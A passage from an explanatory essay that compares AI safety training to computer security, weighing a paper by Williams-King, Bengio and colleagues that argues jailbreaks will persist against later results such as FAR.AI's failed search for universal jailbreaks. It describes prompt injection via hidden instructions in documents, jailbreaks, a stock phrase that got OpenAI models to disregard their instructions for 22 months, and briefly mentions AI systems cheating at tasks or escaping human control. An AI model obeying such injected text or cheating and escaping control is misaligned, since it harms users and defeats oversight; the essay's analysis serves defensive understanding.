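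Even so, Rust lets programmers bypass its checks in sections they mark as "unsafe", and other memory-safe languages have similar exceptions. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found a memory flaw in code that used one of these exceptions, in software that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart. Mozilla says that Rust prevents only certain kinds of flaw, and that Mozilla can't stop all its other work to rewrite decades of old code.

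A chatbot has a weakness much like the careless website's. The model receives the developer's instructions and the user's text as a single stream, and Williams-King and colleagues compare the resulting confusion to a memory error. Keeping the two kinds of text strictly separate should help when someone hides instructions in a document that the model has to read. It would do much less for refusal, because users are supposed to give the model commands. When a user asks for help with a weapon, the problem is the request itself rather than where it appears.

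The database precedent therefore suggests lasting success against hidden instructions but not against plain misuse. The closest equivalent for misuse would be a model that lacks the dangerous ability, or one that only approved people can use. Anthropic has partly done the second with Mythos. Either would end some of the patching but would also hinder honest researchers.

### The case against patching, and a reply

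Williams-King, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues use such cases to argue that developers are repeating computer security's old mistakes in safety training. Some of their six comparisons between the two fields concern AI systems that cheat at their tasks or escape human control. They predict that jailbreaks will keep working until developers adopt more principled defences.

Their main argument is that defending a model takes far more effort than attacking it. When they were writing, bloggers could keep up lists of working jailbreaks for leading models, while new defences often failed against other attacks. One stock phrase for getting a model to disregard its instructions worked on OpenAI's models for 22 months. They also argue that developers add safety too late, after the model has learned everything else, just as engineers had to add security to an internet designed without it. Their most discouraging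 example is image recognition, where nobody had found a satisfactory long-term defence after some 9,000 papers on images altered to fool a classifier.

They contrast this with software designed to be reliable from the start. Professional code typically has 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines, or 6,000 to 20,000 in a program of 400,000 lines. NASA spent about $30 million a year on a program of that length and got the number down to about four. But NASA's engineers could specify what their program had to do, and nobody has written a comparable specification for a harmless conversation.

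Later results are the best reply to the paper. Williams-King and colleagues were writing about safety fine-tuning, and developers have since put separate classifiers around their strongest models. By July 2026, FAR.AI had reworked public jailbreaks but failed to produce a universal one for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so a blogger's list was no longer enough for those models. Mozilla's developers fixed 271 flaws mainly because they had a better way to search for them, which also counts against the idea that only a new design can help. AI developers can likewise use automated attackers to search their own filters for flaws.

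The prediction hasn't failed, though, because experts were still finding universal jailbreaks in leading models in 2026, and some other models remained easy to break. The paper also doesn't draw a sharp line between a patch and a principled defence, so it is unclear what would prove the prediction wrong. A classifier that reads the whole exchange is a new design, but its developers still retrain it after each serious break. Williams-King and colleagues were right about what would help if such a classifier counts as principled, but they underestimated how much patching could achieve if it counts as another patch.
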